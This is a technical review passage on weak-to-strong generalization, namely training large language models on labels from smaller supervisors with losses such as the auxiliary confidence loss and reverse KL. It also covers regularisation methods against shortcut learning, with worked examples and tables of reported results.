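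Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they moved both roles down a level. A small model stands in for the human labeller and a much larger one for the superhuman model. In this set-up, called weak-to-strong training, they fine-tune the small model on correct labels and use its predictions on fresh examples as "weak labels". They then fine-tune the large model, the student, on the weak labels. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, shows what the student could have achieved and serves as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

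$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 84% has a PGR of 0.8, and a student that copies the supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero.

The students can do better than their supervisors because they already learned most of the relevant features in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. With ordinary cross-entropy, students outperformed their supervisors almost everywhere, but by widely varying margins. On 22 language datasets, each converted to two classes, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. PGR was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, and usually about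 10% for predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

### Errors the student can reproduce

The most direct evidence that the pattern of errors matters comes from a small experiment by Burns and colleagues with linear classifiers. They used the features that a language model computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained weak classifiers on some of these features, then trained students on all of them using the weak classifiers' labels, so a student could reproduce any weak classifier exactly. The students were hardly more accurate than the weak classifiers. When Burns and colleagues instead used correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the weak labels' accuracy, the students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of one weak classifier. The students ended up about as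 accurate as that classifier had been before the flips, so training had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of errors. The students quickly learned to reproduce the errors when they all fell on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

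When a real weak model supplied the labels and the student was much larger, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during training. On the chatbot comparisons, the fall began well before the end of the first epoch, when the student had not yet seen any example twice, so it differs from the memorisation of individual labels in earlier experiments. The student was learning to predict the weak model's mistakes on examples it had never seen.

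Burns and colleagues tried common remedies for noisy labels, namely stronger weight decay, dropout and a noise-robust loss. None gave a significant improvement, though they did not tune these methods thoroughly. They also added random noise to the weak labels, which is close to what label smoothing does on average. The students then reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early on, but were no more accurate in the end.

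### The auxiliary confidence loss

Let $p$ be the student's predicted distribution, $w$ the weak label, which may itself be a probability, and $\hat p$ the student's own prediction rounded to a definite answer. With $\mathrm{CE}(q,p)$ for the cross-entropy of a prediction $p$ against a target $q$, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(w,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p,p) = \mathrm{CE}\big((1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,\hat p,\; p\big)$$

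The second form shows that the method is a kind of label correction, with the student's rounded answer mixed into the target.

The student computes its probabilities for each batch of 32 examples, and a rounding step called hardening then turns them into definite answers. Hardening sets its threshold so that the 16 examples with the highest probability of "yes" become yeses and the other 16 become noes, even if the student favoured "yes" for 20 of them. This matches the datasets, which have equal numbers of both classes, and stops the student from drifting towards one answer for everything. According to Burns and colleagues, the balancing made little difference on most datasets but a significant one on a few, and it is practical only with a small number of classes.

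The weight α rises linearly from zero over the first fifth of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The warm-up presumably lets the student learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers count for much.

Suppose a cow has the weak label "camel", and the student gives "camel" a probability of only 0.05. Its hardened prediction is "cow". With α = 0.75, the target for "camel" is

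$$0.25\times 1 + 0.75\times 0 = 0.25$$

If the hardened prediction stays fixed, training raises the probability of "camel" from 0.05 to only 0.25, so the student still answers "cow" with 75% confidence. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 would raise the probability of "camel" to 0.95.

The hardening is essential because if the target contained the student's unrounded probability, treated as fixed, the gradient would be $(1-\alpha)(p-w)$. This is a quarter of the ordinary gradient, but it reaches zero at the same point, when the student's probability matches the weak label ($p = w$).

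Rewarding low entropy directly, which is the confidence penalty with its sign reversed, is also less effective at the same weight. With $p$ as the probability of the weak label and $\ell$ as its lead over the other logit, the gradient on the weak label's logit is

$$-(1-p)\,(1-\alpha+\alpha\,p\,\ell)$$

The product $p\,\ell$ never falls below −0.278. At α = 0.75 the second bracket is therefore always positive, and training pushes towards "camel" at every stage. Only above α = 0.78 can the student keep its own answer against a definite weak label. Burns and colleagues tried an entropy term and found that it generally did less well in fine-tuning than the hardened version. (The formula they print for it has the wrong sign, since minimising it would pull the probabilities towards one half.)

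A student trained with the confidence loss can still learn to imitate the weak labels. If its probability of "camel" crosses the threshold, the hardened prediction also becomes "camel" and the target jumps to 1. A student that copies every definite weak label has a loss of zero, whereas one that keeps its answer on the disputed cow cannot get below 0.56 on that photograph. The loss only adds a second point where training can stop, and whether it stops there depends on the student's answers when α becomes large. At α = 0.3, early in the warm-up, the target for "camel" is still 0.7, so a student could lose a correct answer before the protection takes effect.

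### Results on classification and on generated text

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues had tuned the method on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning on the test cases does not fully explain the result.

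Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they reproduced fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of settings, the students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the weak labels they had trained on. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires correct labels, would have added about 15 points of PGR to ordinary training on the largest gaps between supervisor and student, but only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

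The loss helped little or did harm when student and supervisor were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Smaller students did slightly worse with it. They were also trained with a lower weight of 0.5, which sets the target to one half when the student disagrees with a definite weak label, so the loss did less to preserve their own answers. On chess and chatbot comparisons, other methods worked best.

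Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, tested a version without the balanced threshold. They used five weak models of about a billion parameters each to train seven-billion-parameter students on two tasks. The tasks were judging answers to SciQ questions and slot filling, in which a model writes out details such as a restaurant's name from a spoken request. The table gives the PGR.

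| Weak model | SciQ, ordinary loss | SciQ, confidence loss | Slot filling, ordinary loss | Slot filling, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| TinyLlama | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

The confidence loss helped with every weak model on SciQ, but with only one of the five on slot filling. The slot-filling figures are much less reliable, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 0.07 to 0.10 on the task's scoring scale, so a change of 0.01 in a student's score moves its PGR by 0.10 or more. The one improvement was over a baseline with a standard deviation of 0.72 across three runs. Still, the results give no reason to expect the gains on two-class questions to carry over to generated text. The confidence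 loss did raise the slot-filling PGR slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, when Cui and colleagues combined five weak models and trained the student to predict a distribution over their labels.

### When the student is wrong

Self-training can entrench the student's own errors, because the formula does not distinguish a student that correctly rejects a bad label from one that wrongly rejects a good one. If the animal really is a camel, the target of 0.25 helps preserve the student's mistake.

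With two classes, exactly one of the student and supervisor is right whenever they disagree. Suppose the student would be right on 80 of 100 examples and the supervisor on 70, and they disagree on 30. The student is then right in 20 of the disagreements and wrong in 10. Protecting all its answers avoids 20 errors but keeps 10 that the weak labels would have corrected. If the two were equally accurate, these numbers would be equal and there would be no net gain. The method therefore helps only if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor when α becomes large, which is consistent with its poor results when the two models were close in size.

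Burns and colleagues reply mainly with empirical results. On large gaps between supervisor and student, the student imitated the supervisor less, mostly where the supervisor was wrong. Larger students also reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even with ordinary cross-entropy. They add that two papers from 2020 showed that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a more theoretical reply in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They derive an upper limit on the student's expected cross-entropy against the correct labels. It equals the supervisor's own cross-entropy, minus a term for how far the two models disagree, plus the entropy of the student's predictions and a remainder. If the other terms stay the same, lowering the student's entropy lowers this limit, which Xu and colleagues take as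 support for the confidence loss. But the remainder includes the student's own distance from the correct labels, so it grows if the student becomes confident in wrong answers. The result therefore explains how confidence can help a student that is mostly right, but doesn't answer the objection when the student is not.

Another response is to decide whether to trust each of the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues tried a crude version, training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) also addresses how to select the correct weak labels. It notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than models trained on correct ones, and that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when conditions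 change. In that case, the supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to which labels to keep.

A supervisor's overall accuracy is also not enough to predict how useful its labels will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) considers a simplified student that can express only some patterns, and proves that only the part of the supervisor's error within those patterns affects the student. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ in value, as the random and systematic labels did in the linear experiment.

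### Reverse losses

Some later methods keep the weak label as the target but measure the distance to it differently. Ordinary cross-entropy against a weak label $w$ has the same gradient as the forward divergence, KL(w‖p). The reverse divergence, KL(p‖w), weights each class by the student's probability instead of the supervisor's. Reverse cross-entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log w_k$, likewise swaps $w$ and $p$.

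Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that the forward divergence makes the student match the supervisor's whole distribution, including unreliable low probabilities, while the reverse divergence lets the student concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions. But their datasets have only two classes, so there are no minor classes for the student to ignore. The gradients suggest another explanation. Suppose the weak label gives "camel" 80% and the student gives it 5%.

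| Loss | Gradient on the camel logit | Probability of "camel" at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | −0.750 | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −0.720 | 0.77 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss, α = 0.75 | −0.150 | 0.20 |
| Reverse KL | −0.206 | 0.80 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.066 | 1.00 |

Both reverse gradients contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which is small when the student is confident. A student that confidently predicts a different answer from the label therefore changes slowly, and a short fine-tuning run may end before it switches to the supervisor's answer. With enough steps it would switch, and under reverse cross-entropy its probability for the supervisor's answer would approach 1. Only the confidence loss has an optimum where the student keeps its own answer.

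Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes to predict which chatbot answers people had preferred for harmlessness or helpfulness, using one pass through 4,000 weak labels. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of them. On the harmlessness data, the confidence loss brought a modest improvement, and it worked better when reverse cross-entropy replaced its ordinary cross-entropy term.

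Yao and colleagues also proved that a student trained with reverse KL has a lower error than its supervisor, by at least the amount of their disagreement. The proof assumes that only the last layer changes and that some setting of that layer reproduces the correct labels exactly. They warn that reverse KL may amplify a weak model's biases, which is a serious limitation if the supervisor's errors are systematic and confident.

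Xu and colleagues compared five losses on the same two kinds of preference data, using GPT-2 and Qwen models. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. Their own method, confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, uses reverse cross-entropy for the labels the supervisor is least confident about and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. Their results are average test accuracies over six pairs of models.

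| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 95.23% | 67.36% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93% | 68.03% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% |
| Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy | 95.54% | 68.38% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 95.31% | 68.65% |

The auxiliary confidence loss beat ordinary training for all six pairs on helpfulness, by at most 1.7 points, but for only one on harmlessness. Xu and colleagues say the loss's warm-up needs careful tuning. Their own method beat ordinary training in all 12 cases, though often by a few tenths of a point. These gains are all far smaller than the rise from 25% to nearly 80% in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but Xu and colleagues used different tasks and the gaps between their models were much smaller.

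Xu and colleagues also moved the supervisor's labels towards 50%, which with two classes is exactly label smoothing. Accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy dropped quickly as the labels became less certain. Reverse cross-entropy kept accuracy high even at the equivalent of a smoothing rate of 0.999, because predicting the favoured class with certainty still minimises the loss, however slightly the label favours it. This shows robustness to uncertain labels, which is a different problem from robustness to incorrect labels.

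### Whether the loss is targeted

The confidence loss is more selective than smoothing. When the student and the weak label agree on a definite answer, the mixed target is the same as the original label, so the loss alters training only where they disagree.

In the cow example, a labeller who judges by background gives 50 wrong labels out of 1,000. If the pretrained student judges by the animal's shape, it disagrees with the labeller on exactly those 50 photographs, and the loss weakens only the labels that would teach it to use the background. But if the student also judges by background, it agrees with all 1,000 labels and the extra term has no effect. The loss therefore preserves whichever feature the student already uses. It is not targeted regularisation in the strict sense, because it neither specifies nor detects a shortcut.

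That can be an advantage when nobody knows what the labeller's bias is. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as an especially hard case of learning from biased labels, since most methods for removing bias require the bias to be known in advance. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines data where some groups, such as cows on sand, are rare. It proposes confidence-based retraining without group labels, and reports substantially larger gains over the supervisor when the groups are very unequal in size.

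Burns and colleagues also tested the least favourable case by adding the weak model's answer to every question, so that the student could imitate its supervisor by reading the prompt. Average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The improvement was smaller than its margin of error, 0.108. Burns and colleagues suggest that human supervision may be closer to this case than their main experiments were, because models trained on human text are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say.

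## Regularisation aimed at a shortcut

The auxiliary confidence loss protects whichever feature the student already uses. To discourage reliance on a particular feature, such as the background behind the cows, training needs some information about that feature. The methods below differ mainly in what they require, and are listed from the most explicit information to the least.

| Information | In the cow example | Typical use |
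|---|---|---|
| Where the shortcut is in the input | A mask over each photograph's background | Penalise the output's sensitivity to that region |
| A shortcut label for every example | "Grass" or "sand" for each photograph | Make the representation independent of it, or protect the worst group |
| An estimate of each feature's causal effect | Near zero for background | Penalise features with small effects more heavily |
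| A model that uses only the shortcut | A classifier that sees only the background | Weaken or soften the training signal where that model succeeds |
| Some data without the shortcut | A few hundred photographs from a zoo | Train a teacher to guide the main network |
| Class labels only | Nothing about background | Infer likely shortcuts from the network's mistakes |

Many methods need a group label, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) defines as an example's class together with its shortcut label. The cow example has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. Group DRO uses these labels to minimise the average loss $\ell_i$ in whichever group $g$, of size $n_g$, has the highest:

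$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i$$

A network that judges by background alone with 95% confidence has an average loss of 0.199 over all 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, but 3.0 on the cows on sand. Its worst-group accuracy, the usual measure in this field, is zero. Someone has to know what the shortcut is and annotate it before performance can be measured by group. All but one of the correction methods compared in the reproducibility study also need group labels.

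### Penalties on a named feature

If a mask marks the background pixels $B_i$ of photograph $i$, a developer can penalise how strongly the output responds to them:

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\sum_{j\in B_i}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2$$

Here CE is the ordinary cross-entropy, $n$ is the number of photographs and $\ell_i$ is now the cow logit minus the camel logit.

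The effect appears in a model with only two features, shape and background. Shape adds $a$ to the lead of the class it suggests, and background adds $c$. The cow class then leads by $a+c$ for a cow on grass and by $a-c$ for a cow on sand. The model's sensitivity to background is $c$, so the penalty is $\lambda c^2$.

When the labeller judges by background, the 50 wrong labels make background a perfect predictor of the labels, and without a penalty its weight $c$ grows without limit. Label smoothing at 0.1 stops $c$ at 2.94 but leaves the shape weight $a$ at zero, so the model calls a cow on sand a camel with 95% confidence. With the gradient penalty at $\lambda=0.01$, the best weights are 1.73 for shape and 2.07 for background, and the model still predicts "camel", but with only 59% confidence. At $\lambda=0.1$ the weights are 2.56 and 0.45, and the model predicts "cow" with 89% confidence,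 despite the label it was given. A strong enough penalty on the right feature can therefore correct for a labeller's systematic errors.

However, gradients only measure the response to small changes. A deep network's output may be flat around every training photograph and still change completely when someone replaces the whole background.

A second kind of penalty acts on the network's internal representation $h$ and needs a shortcut label $s$ instead of a mask. A simple version compares the average representation with and without the shortcut, separately for each class $y$:

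$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda\sum_y\big\|\bar h_{y,\,s=0}-\bar h_{y,\,s=1}\big\|^2$$

The separation by class is essential. Suppose the representation contains only shape, coded as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. If 95% of the animals on grass are cows and 95% of those on sand are camels, the average is +0.9 on grass and −0.9 on sand. A penalty on the difference between these averages would suppress shape, even though the representation contains nothing about the background. Among cows alone, the average is +1 on both grass and sand, so the penalty is zero.

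But this version needs correct class labels. If the labeller calls everything on sand a camel, no photograph labelled "cow" has a sandy background, so there is nothing to compare. The gradient penalty doesn't have this problem because the mask doesn't depend on the label.

Adversarial methods enforce independence more strictly. They train a second network to predict the shortcut from $h$, while the first network learns a representation that makes this prediction fail. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) warn in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that such competing objectives can make training unstable.

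### Training alongside a shortcut-only model

It is sometimes easier to build a model that uses nothing but the shortcut than to mark the shortcut in every input. For photographs it could be a classifier that sees only the background, and for pairs of sentences one that sees only the second sentence. The product-of-experts method multiplies this model's probabilities $b_k$ by those of the main model $p_k$ during training:

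$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}$$

Training applies the cross-entropy to the combined prediction $\tilde p$ and updates only the main model. The developer then discards the shortcut model. *UNMASK* (2026) describes the result as giving less weight to examples that the shortcut model predicts confidently, and cites three papers from 2019 and 2020 for the approach.

The early gradients in the cow example show how this works. Suppose the labels are correct, the main model starts at 50% for each class, and the background model gives 95% to the class the background suggests. On each of the 950 ordinary photographs, the combined prediction already gives 95% to the correct class, so the gradient has a size of 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would have without the background model. On each of the 50 odd ones, the combined prediction gives the correct class only 5%, so the gradient has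 a size of 0.95.

| Total pull on the main model | Towards using shape | Towards using background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 500 | 475 − 25 = 450 |
| Product of experts | 95 | 47.5 − 47.5 = 0 |

The background model already accounts for everything the background can predict, so the main model gains nothing by learning it too. But the total signal is much smaller, which may be why such methods often lose accuracy on ordinary data.

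The cancellation works only if the 50 exceptions are labelled correctly. When the labeller judges by background, there are no exceptions. If the background model gives every label a probability of 99%, all 1,000 gradients shrink to 0.01, and the pull towards background is 10, against 9 for shape. Background also led with ordinary cross-entropy, by 500 to 450, so the method has only slowed training.

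### Softening only where the shortcut works

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, set out to avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary data. Their method, confidence regularisation, keeps every training example but makes the target less certain where the shortcut predicts the label. It starts from the probabilities $t_k$ of a teacher, an ordinary model trained on the same data. If $b$ is the shortcut model's probability for the correct label, the student's target is

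$$q_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b}}$$

Raising probabilities to the power $1-b$ and normalising them multiplies every difference between logits by $1-b$. This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class 0.9 and the other class 0.1, a logit difference of 2.197. At $b=0.8$ the difference shrinks to 0.439, and the target becomes about (0.61, 0.39). At $b=0.1$ the difference is 1.978, and the target is about (0.88, 0.12).

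The last column gives the label smoothing rate that would produce the same target from a one-hot label.

| Shortcut model's probability for the correct label | Target for the correct class | Equivalent smoothing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Uniform smoothing at 0.1 would set the target to 0.95 in every row. It reduces the reward for certainty by the same amount whether a photograph supports or contradicts the shortcut, so the relative value of the two features doesn't change. With Utama and colleagues' targets, a student that relied on background would be most confident on the photographs with the least certain targets.

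In the two-feature model, a student can match the targets at $b=0.8$ and $b=0.1$ exactly if $a+c=0.44$ on ordinary photographs and $a-c=1.98$ on odd ones, which gives a weight of 1.21 for shape and −0.77 for background. The student's answer follows the shape on every photograph, but its confidence still depends on the background and is lower when the usual background is present. The method changes how the student uses the shortcut without removing it from the representation.

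The scaling also never changes which class has the highest probability. If the teacher classifies a cow on sand as a camel with 90% confidence, and $b$ is 0.1, the target for "camel" is still 0.88. The method therefore works only if the teacher has fitted the exceptions in its training data, which a large network usually does by the end of training.

On three language-understanding tasks, Utama and colleagues report better results on test sets built so that shortcuts fail, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data. The gain was 7 points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share many words but one often doesn't follow from the other. They say earlier methods improved results on such tests but lowered accuracy on ordinary test data.

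Boland and colleagues use a teacher in a different way. They train it on a small set of medical images selected to contain no shortcut, then train the student on a larger, biased set and penalise disagreement with the teacher. Their main change is to apply this penalty at several depths of the network:

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_i^{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

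Each $p_i$ comes from a small classifier attached to one layer. This design follows from the finding that shortcuts raise confidence at different depths depending on the shortcut. A network trained on chest X-rays with faint noise added to one class was far more confident in its earliest layers than a network trained on clean images. When the shortcut was a small square, the excess confidence appeared mostly in later layers.

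The measure was the difference in detection rate between images where the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis and images where it did not. When a square in a fixed position matched the diagnosis in 95% of training X-rays, the difference was 0.91 after ordinary training, 0.98 with Group DRO and 0.09 with the teacher. Training on clean images gave 0.02. The teacher was less effective when the shortcut was noise, reducing the difference only from 0.94 to 0.37. The teacher had 20% of the original training images, all free of the shortcut, which is a lot of information for a developer to have without knowing what the shortcut is.

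### Less Learn Shortcut

A developer can find some shortcuts in text by counting how often each word occurs with each label. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) call a word biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80% of them have the same label. In LCQMC, a Chinese dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same, the word for "handy" occurs in 35 examples, 33 of which are labelled as matches. About 27% of the words in the training set are biased, and 41% of the examples contain at least one.

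Du and colleagues first checked that the models used these words. Training loss fell faster on examples with biased words than on the others. They then used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. On two of three test sets, a biased word was among the four most influential words about 80% of the time.

Their remedy is to reduce the weight of the affected examples in the loss. A word's score is the largest share of its examples that have the same label, plus a term for how often the word occurs. An example's score $s$ is normally the average over its biased words, and its weight is

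$$w = 1-\beta\,\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

With $\beta=0.4$, for example, the most biased example would count 0.6 times as much as one without biased words. The target remains one-hot, so the loss on each example is still lowest at complete certainty. The method only reduces the influence of biased examples, whereas Utama and colleagues' scaling changes the confidence at which their loss is lowest.

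The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with Less Learn Shortcut. The LCQMC and SNLI test sets come from the same source as the training data, while DuQM and HANS are adversarial.

| Model | LCQMC | DuQM | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.2% → 87.9% | 68.0% → 69.2% | 90.8% → 90.8% | 57.7% → 59.3% |
| ERNIE | 87.6% → 88.2% | 70.1% → 71.7% | 91.2% → 91.1% | 62.6% → 64.8% |
| RoBERTa | 87.6% → 88.5% | 72.9% → 74.2% | 92.5% → 92.4% | 74.3% → 74.9% |

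The method improved every adversarial result, by 0.6 to 2.2 points, and barely affected the ordinary ones. On OPPO, a set of questions from a voice assistant, BERT lost 0.15 points and ERNIE 0.04, although Du and colleagues say the method improves results there too. In sentiment classification, a simpler version improved results on adversarial reviews by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

The effect of Less Learn Shortcut depends on how the shortcut is defined. The method had no significant effect on MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, where only 0.25% of training examples contain a biased word. But BERT trained on MNLI scored 52% on HANS, a test with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. HANS tests for reliance on the overlap between two sentences, which counting single words does not detect.

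### When penalties increase shortcut use

In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examined five penalties on the weights of a linear model. The model has three kinds of input. Known concepts $C$ are features that experts regard as causes of the output, such as a camel's hump. Unknown concepts $U$ are causes that nobody has named. Shortcuts $S$ are not causes. A pretrained network extracts the unknown concepts and shortcuts together, so the developer cannot separate them before training. The aim is to set every shortcut's weight to zero and leave the causal weights intact.

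With $A=\sum_{i\in U,S}\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ for the total absolute weight on unknown concepts and shortcuts, the penalties are:

| Penalty | Term added to the loss |
|---|---|
| L1 | $A$ |
| L2 (weight decay) | $\sum_{i\in U,S}\beta_i^2$ |
| Expert yielded estimates (EYE) | $A+\sqrt{A^2+\sum_{i\in C}\beta_i^2}$ |
| Causal | $\sum_i \beta_i^2/P(i\text{ is a cause})$ |
| Causal effect | $\sum_i \beta_i^2/(\text{estimated effect of }i)$ |

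L1, L2 and EYE use only the list of known concepts. The two causal penalties need an estimate for every feature, and they penalise a feature very heavily if it probably has no effect. Hong and colleagues treat the two penalties as equivalent and test only the causal effect version.

The first proposition is that L2 and the causal penalties never increase the weight on a shortcut, while L1 and EYE can. For L1, Hong and colleagues consider a shortcut that is identical to an unknown concept in the training data. Predictions then depend only on the sum of the two weights, and L1 may put all the weight on the shortcut. For EYE, they argue that shrinking the weights on known concepts reduces the penalty but may require larger weights elsewhere.

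The guarantee for L2 does not hold. The proof shows that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of weights, but then treats those combinations as if they were the individual weights. Suppose the output equals an unknown concept $U$, and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with $U$, with both scaled to unit variance. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on $U$ and 0 on the shortcut. An L2 penalty of strength 0.1 changes them to 0.725 and 0.225, because the penalty grows with the square of each weight and two moderate weights therefore incur a smaller penalty than one large one. If the penalty on the shortcut is 1,000 times heavier than on $U$, the shortcut's weight is only 0.0008, so a causal penalty with accurate estimates still works almost as intended.

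The second proposition gives conditions under which each penalty removes a shortcut completely. It assumes one feature of each kind, with $S=\delta_c C+\delta_u U$. A weight of $t$ on the shortcut then lets the model lower the weight on $C$ by $\delta_c t$ and the weight on $U$ by $\delta_u t$ without changing any prediction. The proof counts all three weights in the L1 penalty, so the penalty changes by $t(1-\delta_c-\delta_u)$. L1 avoids the shortcut if $\delta_c+\delta_u$ is at most 1.

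Hong and colleagues conclude that standardising the features helps, because it makes this sum exactly 1. That is true only if $C$ and $U$ are perfectly correlated, which the proposition rules out. If they are uncorrelated, standardising makes the squares add up to 1. With equal shares, $\delta_c$ and $\delta_u$ are each 0.71 and their sum is 1.41, so L1 favours the shortcut. If the true weights on $C$ and $U$ are both 1, the penalties lead to these solutions:

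| Penalty on all three weights | Known concept | Unknown concept | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| L2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Causal effect, 1,000 times heavier on the shortcut | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

L1 would put no weight on this shortcut if the penalty exempted the known concept, as it does in Hong and colleagues' own definition, because the condition would then be $\delta_u\le 1$. Their condition for L2 cannot hold when the shortcut correlates positively with both concepts, because a small weight on the shortcut adds almost nothing to a squared penalty but lets the other weights shrink noticeably.

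**Synthetic data.** Hong and colleagues then generated an output from two known and two unknown concepts:

$$Y = 4C_1-\tfrac12 C_2+U_1+2U_2$$

They added a shortcut to the training data in three ways and replaced it with random numbers in the test data. When the shortcut combined only known concepts, all the penalties removed it. When the shortcut was $-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2$, every penalty failed except causal effect, and L1, L2 and EYE increased the model's dependence on it. The output equals $4C_1$ plus the shortcut, so the model can use either the two unknown concepts, with weights of 1 and 2, or the standardised shortcut, with a weight of 2.29. L1 penalises a weight of 2.29 less than a total of 3, so it put all the weight on the shortcut. L2 divided the weight between the shortcut and the unknown concepts.

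The third shortcut was the output plus random noise, and had a correlation of 0.98 with the output. Again, only the causal effect penalty worked.

In another experiment, Hong and colleagues varied the correlation between the shortcut and the unknown concept. These are the mean squared errors on test data, where lower is better.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
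|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 and EYE did worse than no penalty even at a correlation of 0.15. L1 removed the shortcut completely at correlations up to 0.33, but at 0.41 it did no better than ordinary training. Training error was nearly zero in every case, so a developer without the right kind of test data could not have told these models apart.

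The causal effect penalty's perfect record is limited evidence for the method because Hong and colleagues set the estimated effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. They did this to study the penalty separately from the problem of estimating effects. The results show that a heavy penalty will remove a feature already identified as a shortcut, but not that anyone could obtain such estimates from biased data.

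A small neural network did worse than the linear model. With the penalties on its first layer, the network kept using even the shortcut that combined only known concepts. One likely reason is that later layers can amplify what the first layer shrinks. Hong and colleagues recommend using simpler models with these penalties.

In Colored-MNIST, one of three real datasets, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the class perfectly in training, and this relationship was reversed in the test. The penalties worked here, with the area under the curve rising by nearly 0.9 when the penalty strength increased from 0.001 to 0.1. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking of the two classes and 0 for a completely reversed one.

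But every penalty except the causal effect penalty also pushed the weights on the unknown concepts towards zero, while the weights on the shortcuts still varied. Hong and colleagues think the test went well because the known concepts were enough to recognise the digits. Those concepts came from a network trained on randomly coloured digits, so the experiment already used data without the shortcut.

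The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Hong and colleagues selected training pairs so that contradictions contained negation words, and reversed this pattern in the test set. Penalties stronger than 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse. The shortcut was correlated with both kinds of concept, and the task was too difficult to solve with the known concepts alone.

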